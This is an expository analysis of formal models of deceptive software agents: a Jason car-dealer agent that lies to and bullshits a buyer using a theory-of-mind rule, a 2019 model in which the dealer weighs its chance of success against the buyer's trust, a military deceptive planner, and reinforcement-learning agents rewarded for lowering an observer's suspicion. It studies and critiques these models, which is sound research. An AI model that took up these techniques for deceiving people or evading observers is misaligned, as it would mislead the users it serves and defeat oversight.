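This inference fails if the buyer is testing the dealer. Caminada recommends such tests to people who pay for advice they can't evaluate. A client who knows one part of the adviser's subject can check the advice on that part and use the result to judge the rest. Caminada's example is reading what a magazine on international politics writes about one's own country. A buyer could do the same by asking about a car that a mechanic has already inspected. The dealer would take the question as a sign of ignorance and might well lie, even though this buyer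 could detect the lie.

Requests are less useful to the dealer. It could send the buyer an `achieve` message with the content "buy the Renault", but in Jason this only gives the buyer a goal to consider, and the buyer needs a suitable plan before it will act. In an example from the companion paper, John asks a student named Bob to read a paper, and Bob's plan applies only if the agent that wants him to read it is his supervisor. A car dealer has no such authority over the buyer, so it has to give the buyer reasons to buy.

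### Two rules for predicting the buyer

To find out which reasons would work, the dealer uses two rules:

```
believes(Ag,C) :- believes(Ag,inference(C,P)) & believes(Ag,P).

implies(believes(Ag,N), believes(Ag,C)) :-
    believes(Ag,inference(C,N)).
```

With the `believes` rule, already described, the dealer works out what the buyer believes now.

The `implies` rule drops the requirement that the buyer already believes the premise. The dealer uses it to work out what the buyer *would* believe if the buyer came to believe N, which the dealer needs to know before it speaks. The dealer adds nothing to its model of the buyer yet, because it hasn't said anything.

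Jason fills in whichever variables the programmer leaves open, so the dealer can use the `implies` rule in either direction. It can start from a possible answer and look for its consequences, or start from the conclusion it wants and look for an answer that would produce it. For example, if the buyer would buy any safe car, a query with C set to `buy(renault)` returns `safe(renault)` as N.

Under these rules, the buyer immediately draws every conclusion it can and never forgets a premise. The `implies` rule also considers N in isolation. If a friend has already told the buyer that the Renault's brakes are bad, and the dealer knows this, the rule still predicts that the buyer will believe the dealer's answer and draw the usual conclusion.

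Sarkadi and colleagues later wrote that the 2018 agent assumes "complete certainty" and doesn't simulate its target's mind to find the best deceptive act. This is a little surprising, since the `implies` rule does simulate an inference. The difference seems to be that the dealer can check whether an answer leads to the conclusion it wants, but can't estimate the chance that the answer will succeed or decide that a lie is too risky.

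### Conditions for a lie, bullshit and deception

The dealer's own opinion of the car determines what to call its answer but plays no part in this reasoning. The table lists the conditions for each name when an agent asserts $p$. Here $\Delta$ is the agent's belief base, $\Delta \models p$ means that $p$ follows from the base, and $\Delta \not\models p$ means that $p$ doesn't follow.

| | Agent's own beliefs | What it intends |
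|---|---|---|
| Lie | $\Delta \models \neg p$ | No condition |
| Bullshit | $\Delta \not\models p$ and $\Delta \not\models \neg p$ | No condition |
| Deception | $\Delta \models \neg p$ | $p$ should lead the hearer to a conclusion the agent wants it to reach |

Panisson and colleagues follow Caminada on lying, but the change from knowledge to belief makes a bigger difference for bullshit. Under Caminada's formula, a speaker bullshits if it asserts $p$ and knows neither $p$ nor $\neg p$. Suppose an honest dealer misreads a report and says, sincerely but wrongly, that a car is fast. It doesn't know that the car is fast, because the car isn't, and it doesn't know that the car is slow, because it believes otherwise. Its claim is therefore bullshit under the formula but an honest mistake under the test in the table, which is surely the better description.

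Caminada's bullshitter also has different motives from the dealer. Caminada compares a financial adviser on commission, who has a reason to lie or deceive, with one whose clients pay by the hour. The hourly adviser only needs to seem well informed, so if he is ignorant, he does equally well by recommending either product. The car dealer is more like the adviser on commission, because it needs the buyer to believe that the Renault is fast and would never say that it is slow. Its answer still counts as bullshit because it has no idea whether the car is fast.

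The condition for deception is the least satisfactory of the three. The formal definition requires a false statement, but the accompanying text allows an agent to deceive with true ones. Caminada uses the word "deception" specifically for giving correct information that will probably mislead. In his example, someone who wants a friend to visit says that the newspaper forecasts good weather. The newspaper does forecast it, so the statement is true, but the speaker knows that the newspaper's forecasts are notoriously unreliable and that the much better television forecast is for rain.

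A fuller account would separate the deceiver's aim from the means. Sakama (2021), in *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic*, defines deception as an act by which one person causes another to have a false belief, and distinguishes deception by lying, bluffing, truthful telling and omission. The dealer's answer about safety is deception by lying. Its answer about speed is deception by bluffing if the Renault is slow. If the dealer has heard that the car was once in a flood and keeps quiet because the buyer hasn't asked, that is deception by omission. Only the answer about safety meets the formal condition in the 2018 paper.

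### The Renault sale, line by line

The buyer wants a car that is both safe and fast, and says so. The `inference` predicate takes only one premise, so one way to express both requirements is to nest one inference inside another. The buyer can then infer from "X is safe" that "X is fast" would be a reason to buy X. With this encoding, the dealer's model of the buyer grows as follows.

```
1  believes(buyer, inference(inference(buy(X),fast(X)), safe(X)))
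2  desires(buyer, believes(buyer, safe(renault)))
3  believes(buyer, safe(renault))
4  believes(buyer, inference(buy(renault), fast(renault)))
5  desires(buyer, believes(buyer, fast(renault)))
6  believes(buyer, fast(renault))
7  believes(buyer, buy(renault))
```

Line 1 comes from the buyer's announcement of what it wants. The dealer takes the announcement as sincere and records it as the way the buyer makes decisions.

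Line 2 comes from the buyer's question about safety. By the `implies` rule, a buyer that believes the Renault is safe needs only to hear that it is fast. The dealer's model contains no inference from "the Renault is not safe" to anything that would help a sale. So the dealer replies that the car is safe, which is a lie because its belief base contains `~safe(renault)`.

Line 3 records the effect the dealer expects its answer to have. Line 4 follows from lines 1 and 3 by the `believes` rule. The buyer now has one requirement left.

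Line 5 comes from the question about speed, and the dealer reasons the same way. "Fast" completes the argument for buying and "not fast" doesn't, so the dealer replies that the Renault is fast. This answer is bullshit because nothing in the dealer's belief base supports or contradicts it.

Line 6 records the expected effect, and line 7 follows from lines 4 and 6. Assuming that a buyer wants the car it thinks it should buy, the dealer can infer `desires(buyer, buy(renault))`.

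Jason generates an event when an agent adds a belief to its base, but not when a belief merely follows from a rule, as those in lines 4 and 7 do. A plan triggered by line 7 would therefore never start. The dealer has to check for that belief instead, for example in the context of a plan for closing the sale.

The dealer's last inference is correct, because the buyer does want the car at the end, but the dealer has deceived the buyer into wanting it for a false reason. The buyer also wrongly believes that the dealer thinks the Renault is fast, and this belief would be false even if the Renault turned out to be the fastest car on the lot.

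### A customer for the BMW

Now suppose another customer with the same wishes asks about the BMW, which the dealer believes is both safe and fast. The dealer goes through the same seven steps, with `bmw` in place of `renault`, and gives the same two answers. This time both answers match its beliefs, and the customer gets what it wanted.

The dealer's answers about the BMW are true, or at least the dealer believes them, but that isn't why it gives them. If we delete `safe(bmw)` and `fast(bmw)` from the belief base, or replace them with their opposites, the dealer says exactly the same things. Someone who audited only the BMW sale would find no false statement and could easily conclude that the dealer was honest.

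The difference shows up when a parent wants a safe, slow car for a new driver and says so before asking about the BMW. In the dealer's model, "not fast" is now the answer that leads to a sale, so the dealer says that the BMW is not fast. It has now told one customer that the car is fast and another that it isn't. If the two customers compare answers, they will discover that at least one was false, even if neither knows anything about cars.

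The dealer could in principle avoid this. Its model of each customer contains what it has told that customer, so it has the record that Sklar and colleagues' liar needed to keep its lies consistent, but the two rules don't use it. A more careful dealer would check what it had told other customers, and an even more careful one would also consider whether the customers were likely to meet.

The dealer also had no need to lie to the customer who asked about the Renault. That customer wanted a safe, fast car, and on these assumptions the BMW on the lot was both, so a dealer that wanted only to make a sale could have recommended it. A programmer could get this behaviour by writing a plan that looks for a car whose believed qualities meet the customer's wishes, and placing that plan before the one that answers strategically. By default, Jason chooses the first applicable plan in the program, so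 the dealer would deceive only when it had nothing suitable to sell. How often the dealer lies therefore depends on its stock and goals as well as its ability to model customers.

### What the buyer makes easy

The buyer in the 2018 example believes every answer it receives, so the dealer can assume it will be believed without estimating how much the buyer trusts it. Real customers know that dealers want to sell cars and may doubt what they say. The buyer has some reason to be suspicious, since after asking a question it believes that the dealer knows what it wants to find out, but it doesn't consider how the dealer might use that information. The 2019 model adds degrees of trust and agents that vary in how cautious they are.

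The buyer also tells the dealer how it will decide. Without this announcement in line 1, the dealer would have no inference to exploit and could only guess what the buyer wanted. It could reasonably start with the belief that people prefer safe cars, but preferences about speed are harder to guess, as the example of the new driver's parent shows. A cautious buyer could ask its questions before revealing its preferences, or lie about them. The dealer believes the announcement, so a buyer that pretended to want a slow car would get answers designed to sell it one.

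The dealer's certainty can mislead it even after a successful lie. If the buyer takes the Renault for a test drive and notices that the brakes are poor, its belief base will contain both `safe(renault)`, with the dealer as source, and `~safe(renault)`, with its own perception as source. The dealer's model will still contain only line 3, so until the buyer says something about the brakes, the dealer will keep planning for a customer who thinks the car is safe. The companion paper leaves inferring other agents' mental states from their actions to later work, partly because actions are ambiguous (a door may slam because somebody is angry or because of a draught).

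Panisson and colleagues' example shows how few predicates and rules this behaviour takes. It includes no success rate, and we wouldn't learn much from one measured in this set-up. The buyer has no other source of information and accepts whatever it hears, so the dealer could hardly fail.

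## Deceiving a target whose trust is uncertain: the 2019 model and its outcome tables

In the model that Sarkadi and colleagues published in 2019, the buyer may doubt the dealer, whereas the buyer in the 2018 program believes whatever it hears. The dealer now estimates its chance of success before deciding whether to deceive. The dealer is again called Donald and the buyer Ivan. $p$ stands for "the car is safe" and $q$ for "Ivan should buy it". Donald believes that both are false, wants Ivan to believe $q$, and believes that Ivan infers $q$ from $p$. Ivan doesn't know whether $p$ is true, but he believes that Donald does.

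Sarkadi and colleagues' main finding is that a suspicious Ivan can end up with the false belief after Donald tells him the truth. They call this *unintended deception* and conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. The result follows from the model, but it depends on the rule that an agent that distrusts an answer believes the opposite, and many people would reject that rule.

### Two theories of how people deceive

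Much of what is new in the model comes from research on human communication. Interpersonal Deception Theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996, treats deception as an exchange in which both people watch and respond to each other. As Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013) summarise the theory in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, the liar has to make up a plausible message, look honest while delivering it, and monitor the listener's reactions. These tasks create a cognitive load that truth tellers don't have. If the load gets too heavy, he stops monitoring some of his behaviour, which may give him away.

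Sarkadi and colleagues take two parameters from this theory, Ivan's trust in Donald and Donald's communicative skill. In their model, communicative skill means Donald's ability to tell how much Ivan trusts him. *Interpersonal Deception*, by Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, who developed the theory, suggests that people can do this to some extent. In their experiment, they paired participants for interviews, half of them friends and half strangers. The interviewees lied or told the truth, and the experimenters made some of the interviewers suspicious. Participants perceived suspicion when it was present.

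The model's other source is Information Manipulation Theory 2 (IMT2), which McCornack, Morrison and colleagues (2014) proposed to explain how people produce deceptive speech. IMT2 draws on a school of psychology that describes speaking and listening as two processes. In *pars pro toto* ("the part for the whole"), a speaker selects just enough information to convey a whole meaning. In *totum ex parte* ("the whole from the part"), a listener works out that meaning from the speaker's words and the context. In the 2019 model, Donald uses a procedure called Pars Pro Toto to choose an answer, and Ivan uses one called Totum Ex Parte to draw a conclusion from it. These procedures do less than their names suggest. Donald, for example, only chooses between "safe" and "not safe", while a dealer who mentions a car's single owner and leaves out its accident is selecting from what he knows.

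Interpersonal Deception Theory and Information Manipulation Theory 2 (IMT2) disagree about how demanding deception is. The first comes close to claiming that deceiving is inherently harder than being honest, an idea that *A Commentary on Information Manipulation Theory 2* credits IMT2 with debunking. Sarkadi and colleagues leave cognitive load for future work, so their model assumes neither view. A later population model, *The evolution of deception*, includes cognitive load and the leaks it causes.

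IMT2 also fits awkwardly with an agent that plans its deception. According to *Reconsidering the Role of Intentionality in Deceptive Communication*, the theory allows for an intention to deceive that arises during an attempt to mislead, or after it. Someone might begin to answer a question, realise halfway through that the truth is embarrassing, and make the rest of the answer misleading. Donald can't do this because he starts with the conclusion he wants Ivan to reach and works back to an answer.

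Morrison and colleagues published the first formal empirical test of IMT2, *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), seven years after the 2019 model. They found that deceptive messages contained falsehoods more often than unclear wording, and unclear wording more often than irrelevant material. Donald can mislead Ivan only with a plain answer, and this finding makes that less of a drawback. Morrison and colleagues also found that people were more likely to falsify information the more problematic it was in context, whereas Donald gives the same answer whether the brakes are slightly worn or about to fail.

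### What has to be in place first

Sarkadi and colleagues set three preconditions for a deceptive interaction. Ivan must know that he lacks a piece of information, he must not already hold the belief Donald wants him to adopt, and Donald must have a model of Ivan's mind.

They regard the condition about missing information as weak, since Donald could also volunteer a claim that Ivan had never thought to ask about. Its main purpose is to make Ivan ask a question. The condition that Ivan doesn't already have the target belief is more restrictive. If he had already made up his mind about the car, he would have to weigh Donald's answer against his existing view, and the model has no procedure for that. The condition therefore excludes much of what dishonest dealers do, such as persuading a customer who has decided against a car to change their mind, or reassuring one who has wrongly decided in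 favour.

They require Donald to have a model of Ivan's mind because without one he couldn't know what Ivan would infer. If Donald answered at random and Ivan came to believe something false, they say this wouldn't be deception, because Donald wouldn't have reasoned his way to the answer. The restriction is sensible, but it creates a problem for their main finding.

### How Donald chooses an answer

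Donald's simplest procedure is Simulate ToM (for "theory of mind"). It takes a possible answer, adds it to what Donald believes about Ivan's beliefs, and checks whether the conclusion Donald wants now follows. Pars Pro Toto applies this check to every answer Donald could give:

```
choice = none
for each possible answer:
    if Simulate ToM says it leads Ivan to q:
        if estimated success >= Donald's threshold:
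            choice = this answer
if choice = none:
    choice = a random answer that does not lead Ivan to q
```

In the car example, Donald first considers answering "not safe". He assumes that Ivan will believe him, finds nothing in his model of Ivan that leads from "not safe" to buying, and rejects the answer. He then considers answering "safe". Ivan would believe this and infer that he should buy the car, so Donald estimates the chance of success and compares it with his threshold.

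The 2018 dealer could already work out which answer would produce a sale. Pars Pro Toto adds the option of deciding that deception is too risky. It doesn't help Donald find the best deceptive answer, because the formula for estimated success doesn't depend on the answer. A wild claim and a modest one get the same estimate, and if both clear the threshold, the loop keeps whichever comes last. The probabilistic tool by De Rosis and colleagues could compare the two claims.

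The last two lines of the procedure are also odd, because they can make Donald lie in order to avoid deceiving Ivan. When Donald decides against deception, he gives an answer that won't lead Ivan to buy, whether or not it is true. With the unsafe car, the only such answer is "not safe", which Donald believes, so he is being honest. But suppose that Ivan would buy any car with one previous owner, and that Donald has a worthless car that has had only one. The true answer would now mislead Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues note that deception can take this form in their model. If Donald thinks deception is too risky, the procedure has him say falsely that the car has had several owners.

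### Estimating the chance of success

Donald's estimate, $\theta$, is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\theta = \alpha \cdot \beta \cdot \gamma$$

Here $\alpha$ is Ivan's trust in Donald, $\beta$ is Donald's communicative skill, and $\gamma$ is Donald's confidence in his model of Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues describe the calculation in terms of conditional probabilities, but they multiply the numbers, which gives a joint probability only if the three are independent.

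Donald has one of two profiles. A *reckless* Donald attempts deception if $\theta$ is at least 0.25, and a *cautious* one only if it is at least 0.75. Because $\theta$ is a product of three numbers, a cautious Donald needs all three to be high. If they are equal, each must be at least $\sqrt[3]{0.75}$, or about 0.91, compared with 0.63 for a reckless Donald. If skill and confidence are both 0.8, as in the model's worked examples, $\theta$ can't exceed 0.64, so a cautious Donald won't try to deceive Ivan, however much Ivan trusts him.

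Sarkadi and colleagues don't say how to calculate the three numbers. For $\gamma$, Donald could use a method from their own 2018 work on uncertain theory of mind. In that work, an agent attaches a degree of certainty to each thing it learns about another agent's mind. The sender of a message uses the reliability of the communication channel, and the receiver uses its trust in the sender. If an agent has recorded the same belief $n$ times, with an average certainty of $\bar v$, its overall certainty is

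$$\min(1,\ \bar v + \lambda n)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small bonus for repetition. For example, Alice trusts Bob to degree 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. When Bob has told her something twice, her certainty that he believes it is $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$.

This works reasonably well among honest colleagues, but a liar can exploit it. Even if Ivan's trust in Donald is only 0.2, Donald can make Ivan completely certain that Donald believes the car is safe by saying so eight times. Donald also becomes more confident in his model of Ivan, since each repetition counts as further evidence that Ivan has taken the message in. Evidence from several agents would be harder to fake. In *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, da Silva, Rocha and colleagues explore systems in which agents tell each other what they think is in others' minds, so that each has several sources of evidence. A dealer could use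 this to pool evidence about a customer with other dealers.

### How Ivan draws a conclusion

In Totum Ex Parte, Ivan wants to find something out. If he believes that Donald knows the answer, he asks him. Ivan believes the answer if his trust in Donald, $\alpha$, is at least as high as his threshold, which is 0.25 if he is *credulous* and 0.75 if he is *sceptical*. Otherwise, he adds the opposite of the answer to his beliefs. He then checks whether he can now infer that he should buy the car, and whether the inference depends on what he has just learned.

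Ivan's trust is a single number that applies to everything Donald says. He doesn't simulate Donald, so he never considers what Donald might want him to believe or why a dealer would give this particular answer.

Sarkadi and colleagues work through two cases. In one, trust is 0.4, and skill and confidence are both 0.8. A cautious Donald meets a sceptical Ivan, who asks whether the car is safe. Donald finds that "safe" would lead to a sale, but his estimate is

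$$\theta = 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.256$$

This is far below 0.75, so he changes his planned answer and truthfully says the car isn't safe. Ivan's trust is also below 0.75, so he believes the opposite, that the car is safe, and concludes that he should buy it.

In the other case, all three numbers are 0.8. Donald is reckless, Ivan is again sceptical, and the estimate is

$$\theta = 0.8^3 = 0.512$$

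This is enough for a reckless Donald, who says that the car is safe. Ivan trusts him just enough to believe it and concludes that he should buy the car. A cautious Donald with the same numbers would have told the truth, and Ivan would have believed that too.

If the reckless Donald is put into the first case, his estimate of 0.256 is just above the threshold of 0.25, so he lies. Ivan distrusts him, believes the opposite, and correctly concludes that the car is unsafe, so under these rules Ivan is better off than he would be with a speaker who does not lie.

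### The rules in Jason

Sarkadi and colleagues implement the model in Jason with two rules for an agent that receives a question and two for an agent that receives an answer. The function `Conf()` returns true if the estimated success is high enough for the deceiver's profile, and `Trust()` returns true if the receiver's profile allows it to believe the sender.

| Rule | When it applies | What the agent does |
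|---|---|---|
| ASK1 | The asker can infer $q$ from $p$, has no belief about $p$, and would reach $q$ on learning $p$; `Conf()` is true | Replies $p$ |
| ASK2 | The same, but `Conf()` is false | Replies $p$, $\neg p$ or "ignorant", whichever matches its own beliefs |
| RESPONSE1 | A reply $p$ arrives and `Trust()` is true | Adds $p$, with the sender as source |
| RESPONSE2 | A reply $p$ arrives and `Trust()` is false | Adds $\neg p$, with the sender as source |

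ASK1 doesn't check what Donald believes about the car, so his answer may be a lie, bullshit or the truth, as in the 2018 program.

ASK2 replaces Pars Pro Toto's random fallback with a truthful reply, so a cautious Donald no longer lies about the number of owners. But ASK1 would have sent the same truthful reply about the single owner, so Ivan is just as misled whether or not Donald is cautious. ASK1 is also limited to confirming what the customer asks. Pars Pro Toto would select the answer "not fast" to sell a car to somebody who wants a slow one, but if that customer asks whether the car is fast, ASK1 doesn't apply. Neither ASK1 nor ASK2 covers a question with no bearing on the sale, such as what colour the car is, so the programmer has to write another rule.

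RESPONSE2 has a side effect on Ivan's records. Suppose Donald says that the car is not safe and Ivan distrusts him. Ivan's belief base then contains

```
safe(car1)[source(donald)]
```

The annotation lists Donald as the source of a claim he denied, so a plan that requires Donald's word that the car is safe would now run. Ivan also has a rule that the source of a statement believes it, so he infers that Donald believes the car is safe. This inference makes sense if Donald is lying, since a liar believes the opposite of what he says. Here Donald was honest, so Ivan is wrong about the car and about what Donald believes.

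### The outcome tables

Sarkadi and colleagues then work out from the rules what happens for every combination of profiles. They don't run trials, so the tables don't show how often each outcome occurs. In the table below, "trusts" means that $\alpha$ reaches Ivan's threshold. The entries give Ivan's conclusion about a car that Donald believes is unsafe.

| Donald and Ivan | Ivan distrusts, Donald is honest | Ivan distrusts, Donald lies | Ivan trusts, Donald is honest | Ivan trusts, Donald lies |
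|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, sceptical | Buy | Impossible | Don't buy | Buy |
| Cautious, credulous | Buy | Impossible | Don't buy | Buy |
| Reckless, sceptical | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| Reckless, credulous | Buy | Impossible | Don't buy | Buy |

"Don't buy" means only that Ivan doesn't conclude that he should buy. Three combinations are impossible because $\theta$ cannot be larger than $\alpha$. For example, if a sceptical Ivan's trust is below 0.75, Donald's estimate is too, so a cautious Donald won't lie. A lie can fail only when a reckless Donald meets a sceptical Ivan.

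Unintended deception appears in the column where Ivan distrusts an honest Donald. Sarkadi and colleagues discuss it as a problem for sceptics, but it occurs with all four pairings. A credulous Ivan makes the same mistake if his trust is below 0.25, though a sceptic makes it over a much wider range of trust levels.

How much wider matters depends on how trust, skill and confidence vary, which the model doesn't specify. Suppose, just to get a feel for it, that the three are independent and that each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that their product reaches a threshold $t$ is then

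$$1 - t\left(1 - \ln t + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln t)^2\right)$$

This comes to about 16% for a reckless Donald and 0.3% for a cautious one. When a cautious Donald meets a sceptical Ivan, an honest answer misleads Ivan 75% of the time, because Ivan's trust is below 0.75 that often. A reckless Donald misleads a sceptical Ivan with an honest answer about 68% of the time and with a lie about 9% of the time. Real trust levels surely aren't distributed this way. Still, the calculation suggests that in this model most of a sceptic's false beliefs come from honest answers, which is a good reason to examine the rule that produces them.

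### Should distrust mean believing the opposite?

The rule is hard to defend given that Sarkadi and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as Ivan's estimate of the probability that he can trust the answer. Suppose Ivan first thinks the car is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and Donald's answers are true 70% of the time. When Donald says the car isn't safe, Ivan should think it 70% likely to be unsafe. A sceptical Ivan instead believes it is safe, because 0.7 is less than 0.75. Believing the opposite of Donald's answer makes sense only when trust is below 0.5, and even trust of 0.4 makes the opposite only 60% likely.

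A single trust level also leaves out a dealer's desire to sell cars, which is the most useful thing Ivan could know about him. Suppose half the cars on the lot are unsafe, and Donald calls all the safe cars safe, along with nine in ten of the unsafe ones. If he says a car is safe, the chance that it is rises only from 50% to $1/1.9$, or about 53%. If he says it's unsafe, it certainly is. A sensible sceptic would therefore doubt Donald's praise but believe his criticism. Ivan can't make this distinction because he has no beliefs about what Donald wants.

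Suppose that Ivan stays undecided when he doesn't trust an answer. We can model this by replacing RESPONSE2 with a rule that leaves his beliefs about the car unchanged, and perhaps records what Donald said as a separate fact. In the first worked case, Donald again says that the car isn't safe, and Ivan distrusts him. But Ivan still has no belief about whether the car is safe, so he can't infer that he should buy it. Every "Buy" in the column for a distrusted honest answer becomes "Don't buy", and the model no longer produces unintended deception.

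Staying undecided has disadvantages. When a reckless Donald lies to a sceptical Ivan, the original rule gives Ivan a true belief by luck, which an undecided Ivan doesn't get. More importantly, an undecided Ivan still doesn't know whether the car is safe. The original rule always settles the question, and Sarkadi and colleagues say that Ivan has achieved his goal whichever belief he forms, because he is no longer ignorant. But if Ivan wants to know whether the car is safe, and not merely to have an opinion about it, then he hasn't achieved his goal and should ask someone more reliable, such as a mechanic.

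Jason already allows for an undecided listener, since its standard rules discard a message that the receiver considers unacceptable without adding the opposite to the belief base. So the finding is about agents that treat distrusted statements as reliably false. Such agents may well exist, and some people probably believe the opposite of whatever a certain politician or newspaper says. The warning is a good one for them, but the finding doesn't show that scepticism in the usual sense, withholding belief until there is better evidence, makes anybody easier to deceive.

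### Was Ivan deceived?

Unintended deception may also not count as deception, since the definition that Sarkadi and colleagues use requires an intention to mislead. They separately define *successful* deception, without mentioning intention, as an outcome in which the target reaches a false conclusion that the deceiver wants him to reach. When an honest answer misleads Ivan, he reaches the conclusion Donald wants, so the outcome counts as successful deception even though Donald didn't try to deceive him.

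The difference between desire and intention is central to BDI agents, and it decides this case. Donald still wants Ivan to believe that he should buy the car, but he no longer intends to bring this about. He even chooses his answer because he expects it *not* to have that effect. He therefore hasn't deceived Ivan under the definition of deception. The argument about random answers supports the same conclusion, because if a false belief that results from a random answer isn't deception, since Donald didn't reason his way to that answer, then neither is one that results from an answer he thought would prevent it.

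In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Sarkadi keeps the term and defines it as a case where the deceiver doesn't attempt deception but its messages still deceive the target. He considers such cases critical for accountability, because we need to tell whether an agent capable of deceiving is responsible for a particular false belief. That is a good reason to keep track of these cases, but also a reason not to classify them as deception. An investigator who learned only that Ivan believed something false and that Donald profited would probably blame Donald, even though Donald's reasoning would show that he hadn't attempted to deceive Ivan.

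*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* proposes to define deception by the sender's benefit instead of the sender's intention. A signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate and the sender gains from this. Donald's honest answer meets both conditions if Ivan buys the car. But the proposal is meant to pick out signals that mislead systematically, and this would be a single accidental sale. A dealer who kept saying "not safe" because it kept selling cars would be a much better example.

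### What Donald doesn't know about Ivan

In Simulate ToM, Ivan always believes what he hears, so Donald doesn't anticipate the accidental sale. Distrust lowers Donald's estimate of success but never changes his prediction of what Ivan will conclude. After saying that the car isn't safe, Donald expects to lose the sale, even as Ivan decides to buy.

The estimate $\theta$ is a poor guide to whether a lie will succeed. In the second worked case, $\theta$ is 0.512, but the lie is certain to work because the outcome depends only on whether Ivan's trust is above his threshold, and it is. In the first, $\theta$ is 0.256, but a lie would have been certain to fail. Donald's skill and confidence affect whether he tries to deceive Ivan, with greater skill making an attempt more likely, but they don't affect whether he succeeds.

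In the model, Donald's estimate of Ivan's trust is $\alpha\beta$, so a lack of skill can only make it too low. If Donald's skill is 0.5, he estimates a trust of 0.9 as 0.45 and a trust of 0.2 as 0.1. A completely unskilled Donald thinks that nobody trusts him, and never lies. This is strange, because someone who is bad at reading people should also sometimes take a suspicious customer for a trusting one. If Donald instead guessed 0.5 for every customer, he would sometimes lie to people who were bound to disbelieve him, which seems closer to how inept liars get caught.

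Donald's confidence has a similar problem. His beliefs about how Ivan reasons are correct in every case that Sarkadi and colleagues analyse, so a $\gamma$ below 1 makes him hesitate for no reason. The model has no example of a deceiver failing because it misunderstands its target, or of a target catching a deceiver. In his handbook chapter, Sarkadi distinguishes the ability to detect deception from a tendency to believe or disbelieve, and classes the 2019 model as one without detection.

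A cleverer Donald could exploit Ivan's distrust by saying "not safe" in order to be disbelieved. This double bluff would be deception under the original definition, because Donald would intend the false belief. Sarkadi and colleagues leave it out because it requires a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have. If Ivan distrusts Donald because he thinks Donald believes the opposite of what he says, Donald can plan around this only by representing what Ivan believes about Donald's beliefs.

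This Ivan believes the opposite of every statement he distrusts, so a programmer could take a shortcut and give Donald a rule predicting that Ivan will do so whenever $\alpha$ is below Ivan's threshold. Simulate ToM would then find that answering "not safe" leads to a sale. The shortcut would stop working as soon as Ivan began to wonder why a dealer was criticising his own car. If Ivan realised that Donald was counting on his distrust, he should start believing Donald, who would then need a different answer.

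## Simulated contests between agents that model each other

Sarkadi and colleagues derived their outcome tables from the rules of their model, in which the dealer was always right about how the buyer reasoned. Other researchers have run deceivers against opponents that have their own goals and learn from what they see, and compared their results. An agent that models its opponent's mind usually does better in these contests than one that doesn't, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the game. In one negotiation game, agents that could lie did no better than honest agents that reasoned equally deeply.

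### Planning backwards from what the enemy must do

A deceiver doesn't have to say anything. Armies mislead each other with decoys, feints and camouflage, and Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a way for agents in military simulations to do the same. Their planner follows the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how fighter pilots make decisions. The agent first updates its beliefs about its surroundings and its opponent. In the "orient" phase, it then works backwards in three steps:

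1. It pretends that the opponent is cooperative, and finds opponent behaviours that would let it achieve its goal.
2. It works out what the opponent would have to believe in order to behave in one of those ways.
3. It looks for gaps in the opponent's perception or reasoning through which it could create those beliefs. Benke and colleagues call these openings *deceptive affordances*.

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft has to photograph a bridge that a fighter patrol is guarding. A cooperative patrol would fly north for ten minutes. The real patrol would do the same if it believed a bomber was approaching from the north. Its radar can't distinguish a bomber from a cheap drone with the same radar reflection, so the aircraft's plan begins with sending a drone in from the north.

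The 2018 car dealer could also reason backwards, from a conclusion to the answer that would produce it. This planner starts one step further back, with what the target has to do, which is sensible because a false belief only helps the deceiver if the target acts on it. Benke and colleagues criticise earlier planners for treating deception as the goal and measuring success by how badly an observer guessed the agent's destination. An aircraft could score well on that measure and still be shot down.

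They also argue that the planner doesn't need a separate procedure for deciding whether deception is worthwhile, because it will pick an honest plan whenever one achieves the goal at lower cost. This works only if the planner's cost function includes the risk of discovery.

The proposal is a position paper, and Benke and colleagues ran no simulations of it. The step from behaviour to belief looks like the hardest to program. A patrol that believes a bomber is coming from the north might fly north, or it might suspect a diversion and stay at the bridge. To predict which, the planner needs a model of how the patrol acts on its beliefs. The more experienced the patrol, the more that model has to include what the patrol thinks its enemy intends.

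### Rewarding an agent for looking innocent

Benke also worked on a contest that did produce measurements. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces *Rescue the General*, a game that resembles social deduction games such as Werewolf and Among Us, but whose players can only move and shoot. In the main scenario, four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and one green lumberjack wants to harvest trees. Red can see every visible player's team, but blue and green can't, so red benefits if blue mistakes it for a teammate or a lumberjack.

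Aitchison and colleagues trained neural networks to play by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Some red players received only the rewards of the game. Others also received a bonus for actions that should make an observer less suspicious. Suppose that red takes action $a$ and that the observer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The observer's probability that the player is red then changes by the factor

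$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a)\,P(z)}$$

Here $P(z)$ is the observer's current probability that the player has role $z$, and $\pi_z(a)$ is the observer's estimate of the probability that a player with that role would take action $a$. Red's bonus is $-\log \rho$, which is positive if suspicion falls and negative if it rises.

For example, a blue player that has seen nothing yet should think that another player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. Say that it would expect a red player in this position to shoot towards the general half the time, and a green or blue player to do so 5% of the time. If red shoots, then

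$$\rho = \frac{0.5}{0.2(0.5)+0.2(0.05)+0.6(0.05)} \approx 3.6$$

Blue's suspicion rises from 0.2 to 0.71, and red's bonus is about −1.3. If red instead walks to a tree, which blue expects green to do 60% of the time and the others to do 10% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.5. Blue's suspicion falls to 0.1, and red's bonus is about 0.7.

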